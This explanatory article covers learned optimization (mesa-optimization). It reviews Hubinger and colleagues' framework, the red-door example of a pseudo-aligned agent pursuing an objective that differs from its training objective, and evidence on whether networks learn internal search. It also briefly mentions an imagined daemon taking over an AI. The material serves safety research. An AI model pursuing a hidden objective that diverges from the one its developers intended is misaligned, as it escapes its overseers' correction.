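# Learned optimization: when training produces networks that search for themselves

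## What is a learned optimizer?

A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a machine-learning model that runs a search of its own. Training normally yields a model that turns an input into an output by a fixed chain of learned rules. In principle, it can also yield a model that, each time it runs, generates several possible outputs or plans, scores them by an internal criterion and picks one that scores well. Training is itself a search for a model that does well on a criterion the designers chose, so in this case one search has produced another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term mesa-optimization for this situation. The paper was motivated by safety, because designers set the criterion of the outer search but nobody directly sets the criterion of the inner one, and the two may differ. The usual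 comparison is with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who often make plans for quite different ends.

### Training as a search over parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To explain training, Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of telling cats from dogs in photographs. A color picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the task is to find a function that maps them to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The designer chooses the general form of the function, called the architecture, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones on a set of training examples.

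Networks are usually trained by gradient descent. This procedure calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats many times. Training therefore moves the network through an enormous space of possible parameter settings toward ones with low loss. The loss normally depends only on the network's answers, so the procedure doesn't specify how the network arrives at them.

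Much of the discussion of learned optimizers concerns reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions in an environment such as a game or a simulated maze. The network's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The environment returns a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that its policy gets more reward.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, with the parameters fixed. The input goes through a series of layers, each computing on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of reasoning one pass can hold. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward, so it can continue a calculation across many steps. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, processes all positions of its input in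 parallel through a set number of layers, and attention lets each position draw information from others. When it writes text, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass and adds that token to the input for the next. Architecture matters because a search needs somewhere to store its candidates and enough successive steps to compare them.

### Optimizers and bottle caps

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches the space of parameters, with the loss as its objective. A planning program that compares routes by length also qualifies, and so can a neural network. TreeQN, a game-playing network from 2018, estimates the value of an action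 by looking ahead through a tree of predicted future states. Its designers built in that look-ahead, but the 2019 paper uses it to illustrate what training might one day produce without anyone building it in.

Whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it, so good results alone are not enough. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't compare options. Its designer did the searching, among possible shapes and materials. Similarly, gradient descent optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the trained network generally computes its answer without searching.

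Filan's 2018 post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* used the bottle cap, an example Abram Demski thought of in a conversation, to argue against definitions based on results. On such a definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would without the system. Filan conceded that the cap is a weak counterexample, because one can add a rule that excludes anything easier to describe as a rigid object. His second example, the liver, is harder to dismiss. A liver is complicated, its owner's bank balance would be much lower without it, and hardly any change in its behavior would raise that balance further. Yet it seems wrong to call the liver an optimizer of bank balances. Filan wanted a definition that people could check from a program's source code without running it, and in a later review of his post he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had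 produced one. Hubinger and colleagues also admitted that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and the term remains in dispute.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger explained why it still makes sense to look inside a model. Two models can behave identically throughout training even though one searches for actions that serve an objective and the other applies a bundle of heuristics, learned rules that involve no comparison of alternatives. In a new situation, the two may act very differently. Behavior in training can't distinguish them, so any forecast of which one training will produce has to rest on the training process's inductive biases, its tendency to favor some kinds of internal machinery over others.

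Results do have a use as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and express the smallness of that fraction in bits:

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

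A maze with ten forks in a row and two ways to turn at each has 1,024 routes. If one route leads to the exit, arriving there represents 10 bits of optimization, where each bit is one halving of the options. If eight routes do, it represents 7 bits. The figure depends on what counts as a possible outcome and on whose preferences rank those outcomes. It also doesn't measure effort, and one commenter on the essay objected that it leaves out the number of trials the process needed.

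Hubinger and colleagues applied the measure to policies. Guaranteeing a given level of performance requires halving the space of possible policies some minimum number of times. Training can do all of this halving in advance, or the trained model can do some of it while it runs. In the ten-fork maze, a network that has memorized the turns and a network that explores the maze afresh reach the same exit, and both require 10 bits. Training did all the narrowing for the first network, but the second does part of it during the run, so only the second is a candidate for being called an optimizer.

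### Base and mesa

In the 2019 framework, the base optimizer is the process that selects the model, usually some form of gradient descent. The base objective is the criterion it uses to select, which is a loss or, in reinforcement learning, the expected total reward. Training produces a learned algorithm, which may or may not be an optimizer. If it is, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective.

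A system's behavioral objective is the objective its behavior appears to maximize, whatever happens inside. More formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring rewards from observed behavior, would recover. Only an optimizer has a mesa-objective, but every system has a behavioral objective, even if it is trivial. The bottle cap's is to behave exactly like a bottle cap, which doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

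The prefix *mesa*, chosen as Greek for "below", marks a contrast with meta-optimization, where *meta* is taken as Greek for "above". A meta-optimizer sits one level above the base optimizer and is meant to improve it, for instance by tuning the settings of gradient descent. Machine-learning researchers often use "learned optimizer" in this sense. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, uses the phrase for trained rules that update another network's weights, beginning with the recurrent networks that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained in 2016. Those networks outperformed hand-designed methods on the kinds of task they had trained on. They were trained specifically to optimize, whereas a mesa-optimizer can be trained for any task and ends up searching because searching helps with that task.

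In deep learning, a mesa-optimizer is the neural network itself, when the algorithm it implements is an optimization process. Hubinger and colleagues warn against taking the term to mean a small agent inside the network. The base optimizer does not have to be intelligent or decide to delegate. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters, and some settings of those parameters may amount to a search procedure.

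An older term, "optimization daemon", made the misreading more likely. *Optimization daemons*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, describes how heavy optimization pressure can "crystallize" a system into an optimizer, which the entry calls a daemon of the process that shaped it. In this sense, humans are daemons of natural selection. The entry also imagines an advanced AI that heavily optimizes one of its internal systems until a daemon emerges and takes over the AI. The 2019 paper aims to replace the term because it grew out of discussions of humans and evolution and carries anthropomorphic connotations, which the paper considers potentially misleading.

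### Red doors

A toy case from the same paper shows how the two objectives can come apart. An agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. In all the training mazes the doors happen to be red. Two objectives then fit the training equally well:

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reached a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reached something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

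Suppose the trained agent is then put in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. If it goes to the blue doors, the authors call it robustly aligned. If it goes to the red objects, they call it pseudo-aligned, because its objective matched the base objective on past data but differs from it on new data. It may also fail to find its way at all. The authors worry about the second case, in which the agent still navigates well but goes to the wrong thing.

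Walking to the red objects does not by itself show that a network is a mesa-optimizer. A network that compares routes and scores them by whether they end at something red would behave this way, and so might a network with a simple learned tendency to head toward red patches. Both have the same behavioral objective, but only the network that compares routes has a mesa-objective.

The paper condenses the relation between the levels into two lines:

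$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

θ stands for the parameters, π for a policy, and 𝔼 for the average over the situations that may arise. The first line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. The second line describes the model with parameters θ, which follows the policy that does best on its own mesa-objective. The mesa-objective doesn't appear in the first line, so it affects selection only through the behavior it leads to. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior in training therefore get the same score, as "reach a door" and "reach something red" do in the red-door mazes.

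More informative training data does not always break such a tie. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But a model that maximizes button presses and a model that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward in training.

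The two lines are an idealization. They assume that the model finds the best possible policy for its mesa-objective, whereas a real network would search imperfectly and probably also use heuristics. They also treat the mesa-objective as a distinct thing inside the network, which is a substantial assumption.

### Two questions

Hubinger and colleagues ask two questions about learned optimization. The first is under what circumstances learned algorithms will be optimizers. The second, which they call the inner alignment problem, is what objective a learned optimizer will have and how to align it with the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers intend. This section covers the first question, which is logically prior because much of the second would not matter if training seldom produced optimizers or if designers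 could reliably prevent them.

On the first question, the paper offered only theory. Its authors expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that inducing it at the time would probably require an artificial setup made for the purpose. They were certain that the machine-learning systems of their day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and said that nobody knew whether future ones would. This left open whether some trained networks searched. The paper names experiments on networks that learn how to learn as the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers, and grants that researchers could hardly have determined whether a given model was one with the tools then available for looking inside networks. In late 2025 Hubinger, by then at the AI company Anthropic, judged most current large language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment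 remains a hard, unsolved problem*. That is an opinion about what the models aim at, and a well-aligned model may or may not search.

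## How can a network act well without searching?

Training can fit a direct rule that maps problems to answers, and the network can then give good answers by applying the rule, without comparing alternatives. This is called amortized optimization because the computation spent on optimizing during training is spread over all the later answers, each of which takes little computation. In explicit optimization, a system instead solves each problem by search when it meets it. A mesa-optimizer does explicit optimization inside a trained model, so the better amortization works, the less reason there is to expect mesa-optimizers.

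### Solving a problem and predicting its solution

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, starts from a family of problems of the form

$$y^{*}(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y; x)$$

Here x describes the situation, y is a candidate answer, and f measures how bad y is in that situation. For a robot, x might be the current angles and speeds of its joints, and y the torques its motors apply. An explicit method takes one x and tries values of y until it finds one with a low f. An amortized method fits a model ŷ, with parameters θ, that predicts the solution for any x drawn from some distribution p(x). It can use either of two losses:

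$$\text{regression:}\ \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\lVert \hat y_\theta(x)-y^*(x)\rVert^2 \qquad \text{objective-based:}\ \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)} f(\hat y_\theta(x);x)$$

Regression needs solutions that another method has already found, whereas objective-based training needs only f. In both cases, training minimizes the loss over θ. After training, a fully amortized model, in Amos's terms, no longer uses f. A semi-amortized model does, usually to improve an initial guess over several steps.

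Square roots are a simple example. Let x be a number and let f(y; x) = (y² − x)², which is zero when y is the square root of x. An explicit solver can look for y between 0 and 10 by trying 5, squaring it, and discarding the half of the range that can't contain the answer. Seven such trials, each halving the remaining range, locate the answer to within 0.04. An amortized solver can instead fit a straight line to solved examples with x between 1 and 4. The line ŷ = 0.71 + 0.33x is never off by more than 0.05 in that range, and using it takes one multiplication and one addition. But producing a hundred solved examples with the explicit solver takes 700 trials. If using the line takes about as much computation as one trial, the amortized solver uses less computation overall only after about 120 further problems.

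The two solvers also fail differently on unfamiliar problems. For x = 81, the line gives 27.4 instead of 9, while the search finds 9 in its usual seven trials. For x = 400, the search fails too, returning a number just under 10 because the right answer, 20, is outside the range it searches. More generally, search goes wrong when it never considers the right candidates, when it runs out of time, or when f is the wrong measure. Anyone who can compute f can catch the line's mistake for x = 81, because 27.4 squared is about 750, not 81. Amos suggests using such checks to flag bad predictions and pass them to a slower conventional solver.

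Amortized methods can be much faster than standard solvers. In one of Amos's examples, a variational autoencoder (a generative model that must solve a small inference problem for each image) handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. A learned policy for a simulated humanoid robot runs about a thousand times faster than a solver that optimizes each action separately. However, Amos notes that training often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have, and that amortized methods typically can't match the accuracy of standard solvers and work best on a narrow class of problems.

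Beren Millidge draws the same distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where he calls explicit optimization "direct". With unlimited computation, he argues, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would only model its training data perfectly, and the data may not contain the best solution. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing, but an amortized player, on his account, has to see millions of games. Nearly all modern machine learning is amortized. The question of mesa-optimization is then whether computing solutions is sometimes the best way to predict them, so that amortized training produces a direct optimizer inside the network.

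### Chess without a search tree

Strong chess programs traditionally search. Stockfish, the leading engine, examines very many possible continuations before it picks a move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a transformer could learn Stockfish's evaluations well enough to play without searching (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024).

The training data came from 10 million games on the website Lichess, which contain about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labeled examples and took 8,864 days of engine time, or about 24 years. The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers, and it learned to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move. To play, a simple program runs the network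 once for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

In blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which the paper describes as grandmaster level. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. The network also found the complete solution to 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result. Against other programs on Lichess, however, its rating was only 2299. The paper offers three possible explanations: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two pools of players are hard to compare, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

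Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Both normally use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the promising branches. They can also play using a network alone.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
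|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The players differ in their inputs and training, and the paper warns against direct comparisons. The clearest pattern is that, within each program, the same kind of network gains hundreds of Elo points when it guides a search. The transformer finished 412 Elo points behind the engine that had labeled its data, which by the usual formula means it would score about one point per twelve games against that engine. It is unclear whether scaling up further would close the gap.

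The transformer's play still involves some comparison, since the surrounding program scores every legal move and takes the best. That comparison goes only one move deep, and programmers wrote it, so it is not evidence of learned search. A smaller version that named a move directly solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, against 83.3% for an equally small version that scored the moves. The paper attributes the difference largely to the much bigger dataset used to train the move-scoring version. A network could still do something like search internally without a search tree outside it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports signs of look-ahead within Leela's own network.

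One of the transformer's failures is typical of amortization. The training labels gave every forced checkmate the same value, a 100% chance of winning, so the network did not distinguish mate in three moves from mate in five. It also had no record of its earlier moves. In overwhelmingly won positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. The researchers fixed this by having Stockfish choose among the top moves when they all looked completely winning.

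Later networks that don't search play better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Leela networks designed for playing strength instead of imitating an engine, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these beat their own networks at comparable size with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) credits a newer Leela network with grandmaster-level play from a single forward pass. The paper's match against a person is weak evidence for this, since the network won all five games against a player rated a little over 2100, well below grandmaster strength.

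### Trading training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. He used the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic grid, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then had snapshots of the 9×9 networks play using search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

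Strength stayed the same when ten times more training computation went with about fifteen times less computation during play, down to a search of a single node. Roughly,

$$C_{\text{play}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.2}$$

Suppose a program needs 225 units of computation per move to reach some level of play. With ten times the training it would need about 15 units, and with a hundred times the training about 1. Jones was surprised that training could so easily replace search, because he had thought that improving play took much less computation through search than through training. He explains the difference by noting that a search during play has to optimize for only one position, while training has to optimize for all the positions that might come up. But training happens once and search is repeated on every move, so, as in the square-root example, amortization saves computation when there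 will be many problems to solve.

Hex has very simple rules, and Jones doubted whether some of the other regularities he found would carry over to different games. AlphaZero's training also runs a tree search at every move, with 64 nodes in his setup. The finished network can play without searching because a search produced its training data.

### Bags of heuristics

You can't tell what a network computes from its playing strength alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal computations of four language models, including two sizes of Llama 3, as they answered prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers wanted to know whether the models had learned a general method, like the column subtraction taught in schools, or had memorized answers.

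They mainly used activation patching. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced the output of a single component with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much the answer changed. Components with a large effect belong to the circuit that does the arithmetic. In the smaller Llama model, this circuit accounted for 96% of the full model's performance on arithmetic. Within the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

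Most of these neurons implemented simple rules. One responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Such a neuron can't single out 158 as the answer. But if another neuron favored answers ending in 8, the two together would leave 158, 168 and 178, and one or two more rules could determine which is correct. An automated test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a recognizable type of rule. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and found that it appears early in training. An earlier study of models with extra training in arithmetic had explained their addition by wave-like number features. Nikankin and colleagues consider that finding real but only part of a more complex mechanism.

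The subtraction result shows that training can settle on thousands of narrow rules where a short exact procedure exists, but it isn't direct evidence against internal search, because column subtraction isn't a search either. OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of earlier moves, provides similar evidence. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim research report on LessWrong, the network works out the state of the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The researchers couldn't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. Later work hasn't overturned this finding, but *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, published in 2025, found that OthelloGPT also represents whether a tile is stable, which matters for long-term strategy. Representing a useful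 concept isn't the same as comparing plans, though, and OthelloGPT had no need to plan because it learned which moves are legal, not which ones win.

### The argument for general-purpose search

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that training should nevertheless lead to search. He defines general-purpose search as any process that takes a goal from a broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. He thinks skeptics imagine search as "babble and prune", which means generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. That is far too slow for most problems, and people rarely do it. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, so they find a free hour and then choose a shop near wherever they will be.

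Wentworth argues that problems in one environment share constraints, such as limited time and money or the laws of physics, so a heuristic that deals with a shared constraint is useful for many goals. A system can generate such heuristics by temporarily ignoring some of the constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so it can use straight-line distance to choose which corridor to try first. Large problems also break down into smaller problems of the same kind. A route planner can find its way from Los Angeles to Seattle by first looking for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so it can reuse one procedure, which accepts any start and destination, for every leg. Wentworth also claims that training is more likely to find solutions that need fewer parameters, because more settings of the remaining parameters are compatible with them. Training should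 therefore be more likely to produce one reusable search procedure than a large collection of specialized rules, provided the tasks vary enough and the architecture can express the procedure.

The arithmetic and Othello findings cast doubt on that last step. Column subtraction repeats one short procedure for each digit, yet the language models learned a large collection of rules instead. One possible reason, given in a comment on the OthelloGPT report, is that a general rule in that architecture may need a separate copy for every place where it applies, so it might not take less space than a list of specific conditions for each square. Ivan Vendrov similarly objected, in reply to Wentworth, that reusing a procedure on subproblems saves space in a recurrent network, which can run the same weights again, but not in a standard transformer. He also doubted that training favors short programs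 rather than small weights. Even so, he wrote that Wentworth's essay had moved him substantially toward expecting internal search.

These findings test only part of Wentworth's argument. Subtracting numbers below 1,000 and listing legal moves are narrow tasks that a network can learn without planning. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that agents in the real world often face situations they couldn't have memorized responses to. If failure in those situations has serious consequences, the pressure toward general methods is much stronger than in a fixed task. Neither the arithmetic nor the Othello study created that pressure.

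Another objection is that, even if the argument succeeded, training could produce general-purpose problem solving without the internal search that defines a mesa-optimizer. Oliver Sourbut noted that Wentworth's definition also covers a formula that computes the best-fitting line through a set of points. The formula takes in a problem and returns the best solution without comparing candidates.

### Mixtures

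Heuristics and search also work together. A commentary on Millidge's post, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, treats amortized and direct optimization as two ends of a spectrum, and the strongest chess programs lie between them. In Leela, one network output suggests which moves to explore, and another estimates who is winning in each position the search reaches. These learned judgments keep the search tree small. After each training game, the network adjusts its suggestions toward the moves that the search explored most, which makes the next search more effective.

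In this arrangement, programmers wrote the search and training supplied the heuristics. A network might also learn both, using heuristics to propose a few candidates and a short internal comparison to choose among them. Such a network would be a mesa-optimizer even if it relied mostly on heuristics. Heuristics can also override look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes chess puzzles in which intermediate layers of Leela's network had found the winning move and look-ahead was working normally. A learned preference for safe play, strongest in the late layers, overrode that solution, and the network chose a worse move.

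## Does variety in the training tasks favor search?

A learned heuristic saves work when it applies to many of the problems a network meets. If each problem needs its own answer, training has to prepare the answers one by one, so a network that works out answers on the spot has an advantage. This was one of the main reasons Hubinger and colleagues gave for expecting mesa-optimizers in varied environments, and people still repeat it. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) write that more varied training environments increasingly favor compact search procedures over encoding a policy directly, which would take exponentially more parameters. They offer no new test, and the argument rests on a 2019 mathematical model that Hubinger and colleagues called a toy with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". In that model, the resources needed to encode policies directly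 grow only in proportion to the number of tasks, not exponentially.

### A budget of bits

Suppose an environment has N instances, such as N different mazes, and each needs a completely distinct policy. Training supplies a total of P bits of optimization power, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. If all of it goes into tuning the network's responses, bits used on one maze don't help with the others, so each maze gets P/N bits.

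Training can also spend part of the budget on building a procedure that searches while the network runs. Let x be the number of bits of search the network does in each instance, and f(x) the number of training bits it takes to produce a network that can do this. The same procedure works in every maze, so its x bits count in full each time:

$$\text{bits per instance} = \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x, \qquad f(x)\le P$$

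One more bit of search adds a full bit to every instance, but it takes f′(x) training bits away from tuning, which lowers each instance's share of tuning by f′(x)/N. More search is therefore worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N. If each further bit of search takes more training bits than the last, the best x is where f′(x) = N, unless the training bits run out first.

For example, let P = 100,000 and f(x) = 5x². Nobody has measured f for a real network, so only the pattern matters. Since f′(x) = 10x, the best x is N/10, up to a ceiling of about 141, where the searcher uses the whole budget.

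| Instances (N) | Best x | Training bits spent on the searcher | Bits per instance | Bits per instance without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 10,000.5 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 500 | 1,005 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50,000 | 150 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 100,000 | 141 | 10 |

With 10 instances, search adds only half a bit to the 10,000 each instance would get without it. With 1,000 instances, half the budget goes into search, and each instance gets 50% more bits than it would without search. With 10,000 instances, the condition f′(x) = N would put x at 1,000, which would take 5 million bits. That exceeds the budget, so x stops at its ceiling and nothing is left for tuning.

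More training does not by itself favor search in this model, because P does not appear in the condition f′(x) = N. Doubling P at 1,000 instances leaves the best x at 100. Search still adds 50 bits, but to 200 bits instead of 100.

### When instances share structure

The least realistic assumption is that instances share nothing. In the square-root example, one straight line worked for every number between 1 and 4. Suppose each bit of tuning helps g instances instead of one. The tuning term becomes g(P − f(x))/N, and the condition for the best x becomes f′(x) = N/g. With 1,000 instances and g = 100, the best x falls from 100 to 1, as if there were only 10 instances. The best x therefore depends on how many instances remain different after the network has learned what they have in common.

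That number is hard to define. Hubinger and colleagues called N "somewhat vague" in a footnote, because an environment can have the same high-level features everywhere but random details, or contain two families of instances with similarities only within each family. The count can also mislead, as it does in chess. In their 2019 paper, they cited chess as a game too varied for tuned heuristics to scale, and guessed that a standard reinforcement-learning agent would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play it well. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues later did well on positions absent from its training data. Whether or not it learned to look ahead, rules from some positions evidently carried over to others.

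Models also seem to learn shared structure early in training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes tasks that share some components but not others. In its theory, and in experiments with transformers such as GPT-2, more diverse tasks led models to learn the shared part first and then the distinct parts much faster. The models could then handle inputs from regions with zero probability in the training distribution. A heuristic learned from varied tasks may therefore generalize further than the toy model allows.

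### What it costs to build a searcher

The model also assumes that f(x) does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment, and concede that the independence won't be complete. The assumption carries most of the argument. Suppose instead that the cost grows in proportion to the number of instances, so that f(x) = N·c(x). Then

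$$\frac{P-N\,c(x)}{N}+x=\frac{P}{N}-c(x)+x$$

and the best x no longer depends on N, except that a large N exhausts the budget sooner. More variety would not favor more search at all.

Whether a network must learn more in order to search as its training tasks become more varied depends on what the tasks have in common. A network that searches mazes has to predict where each move leads and recognize an exit. It can learn the rules once if all the mazes share them, but if each maze had its own rules and the network couldn't infer them from the input, training would have to teach them one maze at a time. So the less the tasks share, the less plausible it is that one search procedure can handle them all. The argument that variety favors search is strongest when the right actions differ from case to case but the rules for predicting and judging outcomes stay the same. Board games, route-finding,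 and many practical tasks fit that description, though the same shared rules may also support good heuristics.

A further difficulty is that a search procedure may be useless until all its parts are in place. The smooth curve 5x² hides this because it assigns very few training bits to the first bit of search. If the illustration required an extra 20,000 training bits for any search at all, search would become worthwhile only above about 630 instances, where the best x would jump from zero to about 63. Gradient descent moves by small steps, so it might never cross such a gap even where a searcher would do better. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability.

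### Limits at run time

The table lets a network do 100 bits of search per instance without counting any computation beyond training. Blind search can't do that much, because it would have to try about 10³⁰ candidates. If a network could try only a million, x would be limited to about 20. Under that limit, search raises the total from 100 bits to 118 at 1,000 instances, and from 10 bits to about 30 at 10,000 instances. Variety still favors search, but by much less. A network can exceed the limit by breaking the problem into parts, for example by checking each fork of a maze separately, but only if the problem can be divided and the network has learned how to divide it.

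Adding the two kinds of bits together is also a simplification. The sum is correct if a heuristic rules out seven-eighths of the options (three bits) and search then picks the best of the remaining four (two bits). But if both reject the same bad options, the sum counts those bits twice. Bits beyond what a task requires also don't help. If 60 bits were enough to solve any instance in the illustration, tuning alone would suffice for up to 1,666 instances, and search would add nothing in that range.

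### Learning not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied the related question of whether a network should adapt to its situation or apply a fixed behavior. They used a two-armed bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, called arms, and collects a reward. One arm always gives 0. The other gives rewards that vary around a mean μ with standard deviation σ_l. This mean is fixed within an episode of T pulls and drawn anew for each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. A larger σ_p makes the environments more varied, and a larger σ_l makes it harder to learn which one the agent is in.

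The best strategy is to try the uncertain arm n times and then keep whichever arm looks better. Its expected total reward is

$$-n+\mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat\mu>0)\big]$$

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after the n trials. The first term is the price of exploring, since the uncertain arm loses 1 per pull on average.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that one pull revealed μ exactly and that T = 100. If σ_p is 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in only about 2% of episodes. Knowing when to switch to it would add about 0.4 to the average reward per episode, less than the 1 lost on the test pull, so the agent should never try it. If σ_p is 2, the uncertain arm is better in 31% of episodes, and knowing when to switch would add about 39. With a longer lifetime of T = 1,000, exploring is worthwhile even at σ_p = 0.5. In the real game each pull is noisy, so a large σ_l can make learning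 too slow to be worthwhile, even when the environments differ a great deal.

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on a grid of values for the two spreads. Each network received its previous action, the reward and the time, and its weights stayed fixed within an episode, so it could adapt only through its internal state. The trained networks largely matched the theory. In one region of the grid they explored and then settled on an arm, and in the other they always took the safe arm. The boundary between the regions was sharp, and the learning region expanded as lifetimes grew. The researchers then trained 1,000 networks close to the boundary, on the side where learning was optimal. Some explored, while others never tried the uncertain arm. The same environment can therefore produce both adaptive and rigid networks, depending on the random starting point. The toy model excludes this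 possibility because it assumes that training finds the best split.

A second experiment placed agents in a small grid world with a low reward in a fixed place, a medium reward in one of five places and a high reward in one of eleven more distant places. Agents trained on short lifetimes walked straight to the low reward. Those with longer lifetimes explored, remembered the best goal they had found and returned to it by a shorter path. Near the end of an episode, when too little time remained to reach that goal, they switched to the low reward nearby. Lange and Sprekeler call this a hallmark of model-based behavior, meaning that it relies on a learned model of the environment. The behavior is consistent with comparing routes, but a rule that combines the time left with a remembered location could also produce it, and the study did not look for a comparison of plans inside the networks.

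Their results add a condition to the argument from variety. The toy model has no penalty for run-time optimization, but an agent gives up reward while it gathers information. Variety favors adaptation only if the agent has enough time to find out which case it is in and then use what it found.

### How many tasks stop a network from memorizing them?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, M. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w, that turned an input x into a target y = w·x plus noise. A transformer saw up to 16 input-target pairs from one task and had to predict each next target. The M tasks were drawn at random before training and then stayed fixed, while the inputs and noise were always new.

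Two ideal methods exist for this problem. The memorizing method stores all M tasks, scores each by how well it explains the examples so far, and averages them with weights that favor the good fits. It gets the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The general method is ridge regression, a standard formula that computes w from the examples alone:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

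X holds the example inputs, y their targets, σ² is the noise variance (0.25 here) and I is the identity matrix.

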